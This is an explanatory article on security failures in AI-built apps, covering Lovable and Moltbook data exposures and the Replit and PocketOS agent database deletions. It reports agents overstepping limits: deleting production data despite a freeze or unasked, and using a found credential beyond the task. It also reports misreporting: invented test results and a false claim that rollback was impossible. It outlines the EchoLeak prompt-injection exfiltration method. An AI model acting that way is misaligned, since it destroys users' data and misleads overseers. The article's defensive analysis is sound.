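# Security lessons from incidents with AI-generated code and AI agents, and the gaps in the public record

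## AI-written code, AI agents and what counts as an incident

AI-generated code is code that an AI model has written entirely or mostly, regardless of who approves it. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or call other services. Many companies now use both on systems that hold real customers' data, where both have caused damage since 2025. AI-generated code has exposed private data, and agents have deleted databases, published a tampered software package and broken into another company's systems.

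In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues distinguish asking a chatbot for a response from delegating a task of several steps to an agent. The agent inspects files, executes commands and changes things along the way, so what it can reach matters a great deal. "Agent deployment" here means the agent in use together with its tools, passwords, instructions and permissions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, likewise attributes harm to the model's behaviour in combination with the access and authority that people have given it.

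Coding agents are now widely used. In September 2026, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of new pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on GitHub, where developers store and review code. That was up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes (2026), in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft*. Surveys disagree about how many people use agents daily at work. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports 68% of professional developers in May to July. Stack Overflow (2026) found 37% in April, in a group that also included students and academics. JetBrains sells developer tools, but even the lower figure is up from 14% a year earlier.

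Dividing the number of known incidents by figures like these does not give a failure rate, because a pull request is not an agent run and nobody publishes how many runs end without trouble.

### A flaw and an action

Suppose three people run a website where music teachers take bookings. An AI model writes the code, and one of the three looks it over and approves it. An AI agent maintains the servers by installing updates, reading the error logs and running commands on the database.

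In March the model writes the page that displays a booking. The page's address contains the booking number, and the page shows that booking without checking who requested it. Anyone who changes 4117 to 4118 in the address can read a stranger's name, phone number and lesson times. The page works for everyone who uses it as intended, so nobody notices the flaw. It could remain for a day or for three years. It does harm only once somebody finds and exploits it, and until then the owners can remove the danger by correcting the code.

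In June one of the three asks the agent to clear out some old test bookings, and the agent deletes the real ones. The harm is immediate and doesn't depend on anyone discovering a flaw. By the time a human reads the log, the bookings are gone. There may be no faulty line of code to correct, since the same agent might handle the same request properly the next day. To work out what happened, the owners need to know how the request was worded, which commands the agent ran, and what it was allowed to access.

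In 2024, an AI agent with remote access to a computer made changes that nobody had intended and left the machine unusable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites the case, which happened to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher.

The two kinds of problem can also occur together. An agent can write the leaky booking page and put it online by itself, and the flaw remains long after that brief action is over.

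### What limits the damage

How bad the June deletion gets depends mostly on arrangements that are much older than AI.

**Production** is the live system that real users depend on, and **staging** is a copy kept for testing, in this case with invented teachers and lessons. If an agent wipes staging, the team loses an afternoon. But if the same password opens both, an agent that has it for staging can also get into production.

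A credential is a password, key or token that lets whoever holds it act on a system. A booking database responds in the same way to anyone who presents a valid credential, whether a founder, an agent or a thief. An agent given a credential can therefore do everything it permits, including things nobody had in mind.

**Least privilege** is the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. An agent that reads error logs should hold only a credential for reading them. Ezell and colleagues list having more tools than the task requires among the conditions that lead to agent incidents, because an attacker who gains influence over the agent can use those tools too.

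A **backup** is a copy of the data that the team can use to restore what it has lost. With nightly backups, the team can still lose up to a day of bookings. If the agent's credential can delete the backup, the same accident may destroy both the data and the backup.

**Prompt injection** is text placed where an agent will read it, written so that the agent takes it for an instruction. It works because language models treat everything in their input as a possible instruction, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak*. Filters can't reliably catch it because ordinary language has no fixed form to check. On the booking site, a stranger could type such text into the teacher's message box and wait for the agent to read it.

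Prompt injection can be anything from a nuisance to a disaster, depending on the system. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) warns about systems that combine access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. The music site's agent has all three, since it reads the customer database, sees messages from strangers and can open web addresses.

### Incident, near miss, vulnerability, demonstration

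Here, an "incident" is an event in which someone suffered a real consequence. The June deletion is one because teachers lost their bookings. People also use the word more loosely for anything alarming that involves AI, which causes confusion about how much harm has occurred.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, the agent might issue the same delete command with a credential that only permits reading, so the database rejects it. The agent has behaved just as badly, but nobody has lost anything.

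A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. The booking page was vulnerable from the moment it went online in March, and would have been even if no visitor had changed the number in the address.

A demonstration is a researcher's proof, with no real victim, that a harmful result is possible. EchoLeak is a good example, partly because people often describe it as more than a demonstration.

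In January 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security found a way to get confidential data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like normal business correspondence but contains instructions meant for the assistant. Later the employee asks Copilot a question about some internal matter. Copilot fetches the email along with the relevant files, follows the hidden instructions, and puts confidential details into a web address inside its answer. The employee's own software then loads that address automatically, which delivers the details to the attacker. The employee never has to click on anything or even open the email. (The attack does need the employee to ask Copilot something, so "zero-click", the usual label, is right about the email and slightly generous about the rest.)

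Aim privately reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May. The two companies made the flaw public on June 11, 2025. It has an entry in CVE, the public list of known software flaws.

Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that its customers were unaffected. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page says the same but cites Microsoft, so the only source for the claim is the company whose product had the vulnerability. Aim adds that most organisations using Copilot had very likely been at risk until the fix, because the default settings left them open to the attack. The attack was feasible and nobody has documented harm to a customer, but this doesn't establish that no harm occurred.

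Even specialists describe EchoLeak differently. Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their title and describe it as the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a live AI product, although they also say that the early private report prevented harm. Kumar and colleagues looked at the same evidence and classified it as a demonstrated capability. They contrast it with a coding agent's reported deletion of a live database at the software company Replit a month later, in which somebody did lose data. Kumar and colleagues' classification is better, because "real-world" accurately describes the product that Aim attacked but easily suggests victims, and none are on record.

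This is not just a quarrel about words, because the choice of definition changes the totals enormously. Kumar and colleagues have 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Researchers' demonstrations and privately reported flaws make up 242 of these, and 3 of the 242 involved real harm. The other 94 records are attacks seen in actual use and failures with no attacker at all, and 78 of them involved real harm. Anyone who counts all 336 as incidents has more than quadrupled the number of events in which somebody got hurt, which is 81. (The registry's authors work for a company that sells security products for agents, so it is to their credit that they insist on this.)

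Near misses probably go unreported more often than failures that cause harm. Of the same 94 records, 38 are failures without an attacker, and 34 of those 38 ended in real harm. It's unlikely that such failures cause harm nine times out of ten. When a database refuses an agent's delete command, the team probably tightens a setting and tells no one.

Ezell and colleagues use different definitions, taken from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose vocabulary many AI policies borrow. An incident requires harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and a "hazard" is any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The refused delete command and the leaky booking page are therefore both hazards. A single category may be convenient for a regulator, but the three owners of the music site are better off separating the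 two, because the page needs a code fix and the refused command is a reason to ask what the agent was trying to do.

### Postmortems and incident-driven practice

After an incident, a well-run software team writes a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from the company's guide to running large systems, lists the standard contents: what happened, what effect it had, what people did to contain it, what caused it, and what they will change to prevent a repeat. The music site's postmortem could fit on a page. At ten past two the agent deleted 2,300 bookings. Teachers had no calendar for five hours. The team restored the previous night's backup but permanently lost that morning's bookings. The agent was using a production credential, although the test bookings it was looking for were in staging. The team has withdrawn that credential and now makes a backup every hour.

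The last two sentences are the most valuable and the easiest to leave out. Google Cloud's *Conduct thorough postmortems* describes the aim as learning, not assigning blame. That rule protects employees who admit mistakes. Teams that use agents can break it in a new way, by writing "the AI made an error" and stopping there. The statement may well be true, but it gives the team nothing to change except the model, which the team probably does not control. Aviation investigators have long looked beyond the pilot's error. In the scheme that Ezell and colleagues take as a model, a pilot's unsafe act is only the last of four levels, and investigators must also examine the conditions that preceded it, the supervision and the organisation. An investigator who applied this scheme to the music site would soon ask who gave the agent a production credential, and why.

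A postmortem normally serves the team that wrote it. In incident-driven practice, a team also uses other teams' failures to choose its safeguards. For example, the owners of the music site might read that an agent elsewhere deleted a live database. They can then check whether their own agent could do the same and, if it could, remove that access before they lose any bookings.

The usual alternative is to work from a general checklist, such as the ranked lists of risks published by OWASP, a non-profit that promotes software security. These lists can include a kind of risk or attack whether or not it has ever caused harm, which is sometimes a strength. OWASP's 2025 list for applications built on language models ranked prompt injection first when, according to Reddy and Gujral, most people still considered such attacks theoretical and there was no confirmed breach. A team that waited for a victim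 before acting would have left the vulnerability in Copilot unfixed. Willison had already seen attacks of this type work against a dozen products, so researchers' demonstrations provided a warning that incidents could not yet provide. It makes sense for incident-driven practice to also treat demonstrations as evidence of what can happen.

But people who reason only from imagined threats also miss things. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, all of which involve an instruction planted by an attacker. That is reasonable for a test of prompt injection, but an agent could pass every case and still delete the music site's bookings without being attacked. The full registry, which also covers physical machines such as robots, has 92 failures that involved no attacker.

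Incident records contain only what somebody chose to publish, a weakness that checklists don't share. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts depend on who publishes, and that people seldom report safeguards that worked. So the owners of the music site should not rank risks by the number of reports they find. One report about an agent with the same kind of access as theirs is more useful to them than fifty about products they don't use.

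## Flaws in AI-written code: Lovable, Moltbook and Moonwell

The booking page on the music site exposed one stranger's booking at a time. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found a worse version of this flaw in AI-written apps, where a single request could fetch a whole table of other people's data.

### A database that anyone can address

In the traditional design, a visitor's browser sends requests to a program on the owners' server. Only that program has the database credential, so it can block requests for someone else's booking.

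Lovable, a service that builds web apps from a customer's plain-language description, mostly doesn't use that program. Palmer (2025) explains in *CVE-2025-48757* that Lovable's apps run in the visitor's browser and send requests straight to the database. Supabase, a database hosting company, often provides the database.

The browser needs a key to reach the database, so the key is in the code that every visitor downloads, where anyone can copy it. Supabase intends the key to be public, although it looks like a leaked password. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, compares it to a project identifier. Publishing the key is safe as long as the database itself restricts what each user can see.

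Row-level security is the feature that makes this decision. The owners attach rules to a table, and the database applies them to each row before it returns or changes anything. If the music site worked this way, its table of bookings might look like this:

| id | teacher_id | student | phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4117 | T-12 | Ana | 555-0141 |
| 4118 | T-30 | Ben | 555-0178 |
| 4119 | T-12 | Chloe | 555-0103 |

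When teacher T-12 opens the calendar, the browser requests the bookings that belong to T-12. But visitors control their own browsers, so anyone can open the developer tools, copy that request, change it to ask for every booking and send it again. Without row-level security, the database returns all three rows. Similar requests can change a phone number or delete a booking.

Two lines would close the gap:

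```sql
ALTER TABLE bookings ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY "own bookings" ON bookings FOR SELECT TO authenticated USING ((SELECT auth.uid()) = teacher_id);
```

The first line makes the database block all access that no rule allows. The second lets logged-in teachers read the rows that carry their own identifier. The request for everything now returns two bookings to T-12 and none to a visitor who hasn't logged in. Nobody can use the public key to change a booking, even their own, until the team writes another rule that allows it.

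An app can easily go online without these lines because everything works when both are missing. If a developer adds only the first, the calendar goes blank and somebody notices. Also, according to Palmer, Supabase turns on row-level security by default for tables that a person creates in its visual editor, but not for tables that somebody creates with database commands. An AI model that sets up a database by writing commands would miss a safeguard that a beginner using the visual editor gets automatically.

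### Lovable

Matt Palmer, who exposed Lovable's problem, had a commercial interest in it as an employee of Replit, which also sells a tool for building apps with AI. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes coming across the flaw on March 20, 2025 on Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. Palmer altered one of the site's own requests and got the email addresses of about 500 users.

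Palmer pointed this out publicly on Twitter. Lovable denied there was an issue, then deleted its tweets and took down the site, Linkable, which later came back with a $2 fee. Palmer also misread the problem at first, blaming the visible key when the actual cause was the missing row-level security.

Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then checked whether Linkable was an isolated case. Lovable's showcase site for customers' projects had the same flaw, so they got the full list of projects by altering a request to it. They wrote a script that opened each project's homepage, recorded the requests that the page made to outside services, and repeated each request with its conditions removed.

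The script examined 1,645 projects and found inadequate access rules in 170 of them, or 10.3%. Together, these projects had 303 open addresses through which a stranger could get names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services, such as Google Maps. A thief can use such a key to run up charges on the app owner's account.

Palmer emailed Lovable on March 21, and Lovable confirmed receipt three days later but sent no further reply. On April 14 an engineer at the software company Palantir, who had found the flaw independently, posted about extracting people's debts and home addresses from Lovable apps. Palmer calls this active exploitation. The post shows that a second person could extract the data, but Palmer describes no case of someone using it for fraud. Palmer and Low gave Lovable 45 days' notice on April 14 and published their findings on May 29.

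The flaw is now in the CVE list as CVE-2025-48757. Spain's national cybersecurity institute reproduces the entry in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), which rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and includes Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app. The US standards agency's version, NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, therefore labels the entry "Disputed".

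Lovable's position has some merit, because only the owner of an app knows which of its data is private. Without that knowledge, a tool can have trouble telling a table of concerts, which should be public, from a table of customers, which should be private.

But people use Lovable so that they don't have to understand databases. Most of them have presumably never heard of row-level security, and they can't take responsibility for a setting they don't know exists. Lovable's objection is even weaker because its own showcase, which ran on one of its own databases, had the flaw. So did Linkable, a site that Palmer says a Lovable employee maintained. If the company's own people could not reliably get the rules right with its product, it was unreasonable to expect this of customers who had typed in a description of an app.

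### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, drew enormous attention in its first days, early in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* names Matt Schlicht as the network's creator. "Vibe coding" means describing to an AI model what a program should do and letting the model write the code. Schlicht said, "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook."

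That makes the case unusually clear. With most flawed software, outsiders can't tell how much of the code came from a model, but here the owner volunteered the answer. (The founder did claim the "vision for the technical architecture", so it remains unclear who chose to connect browsers directly to the database.)

Wiz's researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found a Supabase key in the code that their browser had downloaded. As with Lovable, the key was meant to be public, but the access rules that should have protected the data were missing. The researchers requested the names and secret tokens of three agents from the database and received them. They then requested nonexistent tables, because the error messages suggested the names of real ones, and used those names to map the whole database, which held about 4.75 million records.

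The most serious exposure was 1.5 million tokens, one for each agent on the site. Anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. Only about 17,000 people had registered all those agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz also reports 35,000 exposed email addresses, many from people who had signed up for a product that Moltbook had not yet launched.

The database also held 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some contained working credentials for other companies' services, including OpenAI keys in plain text, so Moltbook's missing rules put accounts on those services at risk too.

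Visitors could write to the database too. Wiz proved this by changing the title and text of a live post. Thousands of AI agents were reading Moltbook, so an attacker could have planted a prompt injection in a popular post to steer other people's agents, some of which may have held credentials for their owners' email or files.

Moltbook responded quickly. Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC on January 31, 2026, and 83 minutes later Moltbook secured the tables with the tokens and the owners' details. A second fix, at 00:13, secured the private messages. At 00:31 Wiz found that it could still edit posts, and Moltbook blocked that 13 minutes later. Wiz then found more open tables, including the one with the sign-up addresses, and Moltbook closed the last of them at 01:00, just under three hours after the report.

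Row-level security is a separate setting for each table, and reading and writing need separate rules, so Wiz is a little misleading when it traces the whole exposure to a single configuration setting. These separate settings and rules are why one report led to four rounds of repairs. A team that fixes only the reported table has probably left others open.

Closing the tables also does not remove copies made earlier. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently, and others may have too. Wiz's timeline does not list Moltbook replacing the 1.5 million tokens or searching its logs for earlier intruders. The published evidence shows that Moltbook had a serious vulnerability, which researchers demonstrated on the live site, but not whether anyone stole data.

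Moltbook's three hours and Lovable's ten weeks are not directly comparable, because Moltbook had one database to repair, while Lovable's flaw was spread over a great many customers' apps. Switching on strict rules in all of those apps at once would have broken many of them. But Lovable could have warned the customers in March, and according to Palmer it still had not by the end of May.

### Rules that exist but are wrong

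Palmer and Wiz both conclude that app-generating tools should turn on row-level security by default. That would have prevented much of the damage described so far, but it would not catch a rule that exists and is wrong. Incorrect rules are a harder problem because the code looks finished to a reviewer.

Linkable became an example of this. When Palmer returned to the site on May 24, two months after the first report, somebody had moved the data and added access rules. The rules appeared to work for a logged-in user. Palmer then removed the part of the request that identified the user, so the database treated the request as coming from an anonymous visitor. The restrictions no longer applied, which gave anonymous visitors more access than logged-in users.

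Palmer could also add records, and created one with the payment status set to "paid". Linkable charged its users through the payment company Stripe, but it evidently relied on its own database to determine who had paid. So the flaw now let visitors use the product without paying, as well as access other people's data.

Lovable had released a security scanner on April 24, between Palmer's two visits. The scanner checked only whether a table had an access rule, not whether the rule made sense, so a rule that allowed everyone would pass. Palmer's advisory gives April 24 as the date of a patch but also states, fairly, that no fixed version exists. A scanner like this may even make matters worse, since an owner who sees a clean result has less reason to look further.

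Better automatic checks could catch "allow everyone" on a table called "users", but they can't in general work out what the owner wanted. Palmer recommends testing by hand, first by requesting data without logging in, then by logging in as one user and trying to read another's data. On the music site this would take a few minutes with two made-up teacher accounts. It tests what the database does, so it works even if nobody on the team can read the rules.

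That test could miss the mistake of storing public and sensitive data in the same table. Row-level security allows or blocks access to whole rows, so a visitor who is allowed to see a teacher's name can also see the bank details in the same row. Palmer's remedy is to put the sensitive columns in a separate table with its own rules.

Plausible code can also be wrong outside its access rules. In February 2026, Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, had an error in its price feed. A reviewer who checks that the code runs and looks tidy can miss a wrong price formula. The error counts as a failure of AI-generated code only if a model wrote all or most of the formula. A label naming a model as co-author of a code change would not settle that, because it doesn't show who wrote which line or who chose the formula. Moonwell is therefore weak evidence about AI-generated code, much weaker than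 Moltbook, however large the loss.

### How common such flaws are

Palmer and Low's 10.3% is only a rough estimate of the rate at which AI-written apps leak data, with errors in both directions.

The percentage could be too low because the script checked only homepages and never logged in, and an app's most sensitive data is usually behind the login. Palmer also doesn't say how many of the 1,645 projects had a database. Projects without one, such as one-page advertisements, can't have this flaw, so any in the sample lower the percentage.

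It could also be too high, because some tables are meant to be public. A script that requests every row of a concert listing will get them all, and that isn't a flaw. Palmer doesn't explain how the two researchers separated such tables from the rest. The examples they published, including tables of users and transactions, clearly weren't meant to be public, but they are only some of the 303.

The sample also came from one company's showcase in March 2025. Models and tools have changed a great deal since then, so the figure is weak evidence about apps built today.

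The more basic objection is that nobody ran the same script on hand-written apps. Human programmers leave out access rules too. In the first email to Lovable, Palmer partly blamed users who don't fully understand Supabase's settings, a problem Supabase's customers had whether or not a model wrote their code. Wiz reports that secrets frequently end up in the browser code of vibe-coded apps, but gives no count or comparison with other apps.

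To find out whether AI models write less secure code than human programmers, researchers would have to give both the same tasks and attack the resulting programs in the same way. They would also have to decide which programmers to use. Many of Lovable's customers would never have hired an experienced engineer, the obvious choice for the comparison. Without the tool, they would have built nothing or copied something from a tutorial.

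Even if a fair comparison showed that models make fewer mistakes per app than a typical programmer, the number of leaking apps could still rise. Wiz observes that building an app has become far easier, but building a secure one has not become easier at the same pace. People who could never have put an app online before are now running apps that collect strangers' phone numbers. A bad default in a popular tool also affects every app the tool builds, whereas a careless programmer can set up only a limited number of databases in a year.

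## Deleted production databases: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

AI agents caused the two best-known deletions of live databases while working for the customers they harmed, and nobody had to exploit a flaw. In July 2025 a Replit agent wiped a database of business contacts. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the records of car rental companies that used software from a small firm called PocketOS. Both customers got their data back, though neither was sure at first that they would.

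### Replit, July 2025

Replit's agent writes apps for customers and runs them on Replit's servers. Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for people who start software businesses. On July 12, 2025, he blogged about trying Replit, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

Lemkin spent nine days having the agent build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a press account reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* on a University of Alicante blog. He then declared a code freeze, when nobody may change anything, and told the agent about it. The agent ran commands on the database anyway and erased it. The lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin announced the deletion on X on July 18.

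The agent also gave Lemkin invented test results and falsely claimed that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent, though The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide offered a rollback that also reversed database changes. Replit was able to recover the data.

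SFist (2025) reports Lemkin's view that the agent was attempting a cover-up. A more mundane explanation for the claim about the rollback is that the agent generated an answer to Lemkin's question without any information on the subject. According to SaaStr's own analysis, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollbacks.

On July 20 Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote of the deletion, "Unacceptable and should never be possible," in a post that CodeConductor reproduces. He said Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. Replit also announced a one-click restore and a planning mode, in which the agent can talk but not change anything. It also gave the agent better access to the documentation, according to Plushcap's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, a summary of Replit's own post.

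These changes correspond closely to the barriers that were missing in July. The freeze was an instruction that Lemkin had typed to the agent, and Replit had no mode that would have enforced it, though Fortune's description of it as a protective measure makes it sound like a setting. Nothing separated the agent's workspace from the live contacts, because until the change Replit's apps used one database for both development and live customer data, as Replit acknowledged in an announcement that PulseAugur carries. The rollback could have restored the contacts quickly, but the agent, which Lemkin was relying on for advice, told him it would not work.

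Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* explains that new apps on Replit now start with an empty production database, and that a developer has to move changes into it by hand. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent works on the development database and, for most apps, can view production data only through a read-only copy. If an agent ignored a freeze under this arrangement, it would damage the development database.

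### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, published a long account during the emergency, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS used the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Another company, Railway, hosted its servers and data.

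On the afternoon of Friday, April 24, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it came across a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk, at Railway. It needed a token for that and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane's team had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the host instructions:

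```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The command identifies the disk only by a string of letters and digits, with no mention of production, PocketOS or bookings, so even a human who saw it run might not have noticed anything wrong. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database and every recent backup that Crane could see. The newest remaining copy was three months old.

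On Saturday morning people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS put the three-month-old copy online, which got its customers working again. But customers who had signed up after the copy was made no longer had PocketOS accounts, and Stripe kept billing them.

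Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in on Sunday evening and restored the data within an hour, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*.

Sources give different dates for the deletion. Crane's post puts it on Friday, April 24, and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page also gives April 24. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday.

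The length of the outage is also uncertain. Euronews (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours, and others repeated the figure. In Crane's post, however, 30 hours is how long PocketOS had been waiting for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. By then customers were already working with the old copy, and PocketOS did not get the full data back until Sunday, about two days after the deletion.

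An ordinary barrier could have stopped the agent or limited the damage at almost every step. The agent was working in staging, but it could read a file containing a credential that also worked on production. The team wanted that credential for web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete storage. Railway's API deleted the storage immediately, while the dashboard customers use to manage their servers would have waited 48 hours. No person approved the command before it ran.

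The backups failed as a safeguard because they depended on the disk they were supposed to protect. Under the schedules in Railway's *Backups*, a customer could keep daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days. A customer using all three schedules would have had around a dozen copies, and a single command would have made all of them unavailable.

### The two accounts, and what came back

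Railway gave its version after the recovery, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), and The Deep Dive both looked for a statement from Cursor or Anthropic and found none.

| | Crane, on Saturday | Abdelwahab, for Railway, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Railway gave no warning of its powers; every token can do everything | It had the broadest of several scopes; narrower ones existed, but the process didn't make the choice obvious |
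| The deletion | Immediate, with no confirmation | Immediate, because this older route lacked the dashboard's 48-hour delay |
| The backups | Stored in the same volume and deleted with it | The customer's backups looked unavailable; Railway also keeps separate copies offsite |
| The data | Three months missing | All recovered |

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Crane wrote before the recovery and could see only what Railway's dashboard showed. The main dispute is about the token. The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, tried creating one and found that both sides were partly right. Railway did have narrower tokens, but the creation page offered no choice of scope, which depended on where in the product the user started. Even the narrowest token allowed any action within one environment. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But a token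 for managing the production system's web domains could still have deleted that system's disks, so PocketOS could not have fully followed the rule of least privilege with such a token.

PocketOS probably got back all or nearly all of its data, although the only explicit statement that it did comes from Railway, which had the most to gain from saying so. Abdelwahab writes that all the data came back, and Tom's Hardware says it was recovered "apparently in full". Crane confirmed on X that Railway had recovered the data, without saying whether anything was missing. The Deep Dive reports that a three-month gap remained, but this is probably a mistake. The gap it describes runs from PocketOS's last outside backup to the deletion, which is what was missing on Saturday, before Railway restored anything from its own, much newer copies.

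Other retellings changed details besides the ending. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) says that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Cursor is a separate product that was using Anthropic's model. By September the story had changed further. In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), the agent finds a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, deletes the database, and then looks for the backups and deletes those too.

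Smith's article changes the Railway token to an AWS key and the single command to a hunt. A team that learned from this version would check its AWS keys and perhaps lock its backups away from the agent, but it would not think to ask the question that mattered, which is whether deleting a disk also deletes its backups. The article is based on an interview with the head of AppViewX, a company that sells control over such credentials, and describes how the company's product would have flagged the AWS key, which does not appear in Crane's report of the incident.

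### Rules in a prompt, and permissions

Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. Crane's project included written safety rules, and Cursor adds its own instructions. The model receives all of these as text along with the task. They make a forbidden action less likely but not impossible, because the model that reads them also chooses the next command.

A permission works differently. The database or the host checks the credential that comes with a command, and it never sees the prompt. Suppose the owners of the music site create a separate database account for their agent and let it read the error log:

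```sql
CREATE ROLE agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON error_log TO agent;
```

If the agent now tries to delete the bookings through this account, the database returns the error "permission denied for table bookings". The deletion fails whether the agent misunderstood the task, followed a prompt injection or ignored a freeze.

Another weakness of written rules is that their author has to think of every forbidden action in advance, whereas the two lines of SQL above also block actions that nobody thought of. Crane's post includes an example, though Crane doesn't point it out. The agent quoted at length one of its rules, which prohibits destructive *git* commands. Git is the program developers use to track versions of their code. It has nothing to do with deleting a disk at Railway, so the agent could have fully obeyed that rule and still deleted the database.

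Giving an agent a credential with limited permissions isn't enough if it can read a more powerful one on the same machine. The agent at PocketOS found such a token in a file, and Railway accepted it. Railway overlooks this when it recommends its connector for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of actions and uses short-lived tokens. Abdelwahab writes that with the connector "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That can be true only of an agent that has no other way to access Railway, and the one at PocketOS had a command line and a token.

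Some agents also need permission to delete things. The music site's agent could not clear out old test bookings without it, and a database carries out wanted and unwanted deletions alike. Crane wants hosts to demand a confirmation that an agent can't give by itself, such as a reply to a text message. The Daily WTF is sceptical, because most cloud hosts carry out any command that comes with a valid credential, and customers' automatic scripts depend on that. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API. This is better than a confirmation for most purposes, since scripts keep working and the owner can still undo a mistake. Crane was contacting Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so 48 hours would have been more than enough.

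Railway's 48-hour delay protects against the deletion of a volume, but not against destructive commands run inside a database. In a later thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who ran a database for a children's science education franchise asked for the same rescue PocketOS had received. The reply was that the cases were very different. PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole volume, which Railway can see and has safeguards for. This customer had run a command inside the database, which looks like normal use to the host. The agent at Replit also did its damage with database commands, so the delay would not protect a team on Railway against a repeat of that incident.

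Written rules are still worth having because they take little effort, probably prevent many bad attempts, and can express wishes that no permission can, such as "ask me before you rename a column". But a team shouldn't rely on them to protect anything it can't do without. Crane cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

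### The "confessions"

Both agents produced apparent admissions of guilt. Replit's agent called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said it had "panicked". When Crane asked Cursor's agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it had been given. Crane treats this reply as testimony, "the agent on the record, in writing", and put it in the title of the post.

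The Daily WTF objects that a language model cannot go on the record about anything. When Crane asked his question, the model generated a plausible continuation of the conversation, and it could list the rules it had broken because they were in its input. The site suggests that the right questions would also get it to confess to things it had not done. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* adds that agents run on the same obsequious models as consumer chatbots. Such a model tends to apologize when an upset customer demands an explanation, whatever the cause was.

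The agent's reply has some value because part of it summarizes what the agent did, which anyone with the log can check. The agent did delete a volume, and by Crane's account nobody had asked it to. But the reply doesn't establish why. The agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is right, clearer labels on production disks might have helped. If the agent had seen that the disk belonged to production and went ahead anyway, labels would have made no difference. The agent could easily have written the same reply in either case.

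The Replit case gives a more direct reason for distrust. The agent's statement that nobody could restore the data was false, and it concerned a documented feature of the product the agent was part of. Nobody can check whether the agent "panicked", and it would be odd to believe its account of its own state of mind after that error.

The log of commands and results up to the deletion would be better evidence than the agent's confession, because it would show what the agent had read about that disk. Anything the model wrote while deciding what to do is also stronger evidence than what it wrote afterwards, though it isn't proof either. A team could get the best evidence by rebuilding the situation with fake data and a harmless token, running the same task fifty times, and counting how often the agent looks for credentials. It could then move the token or reword the rule and run the task again.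 Crane's post includes the deletion command and the confession, but not the log of what happened between the credential mismatch and the deletion.

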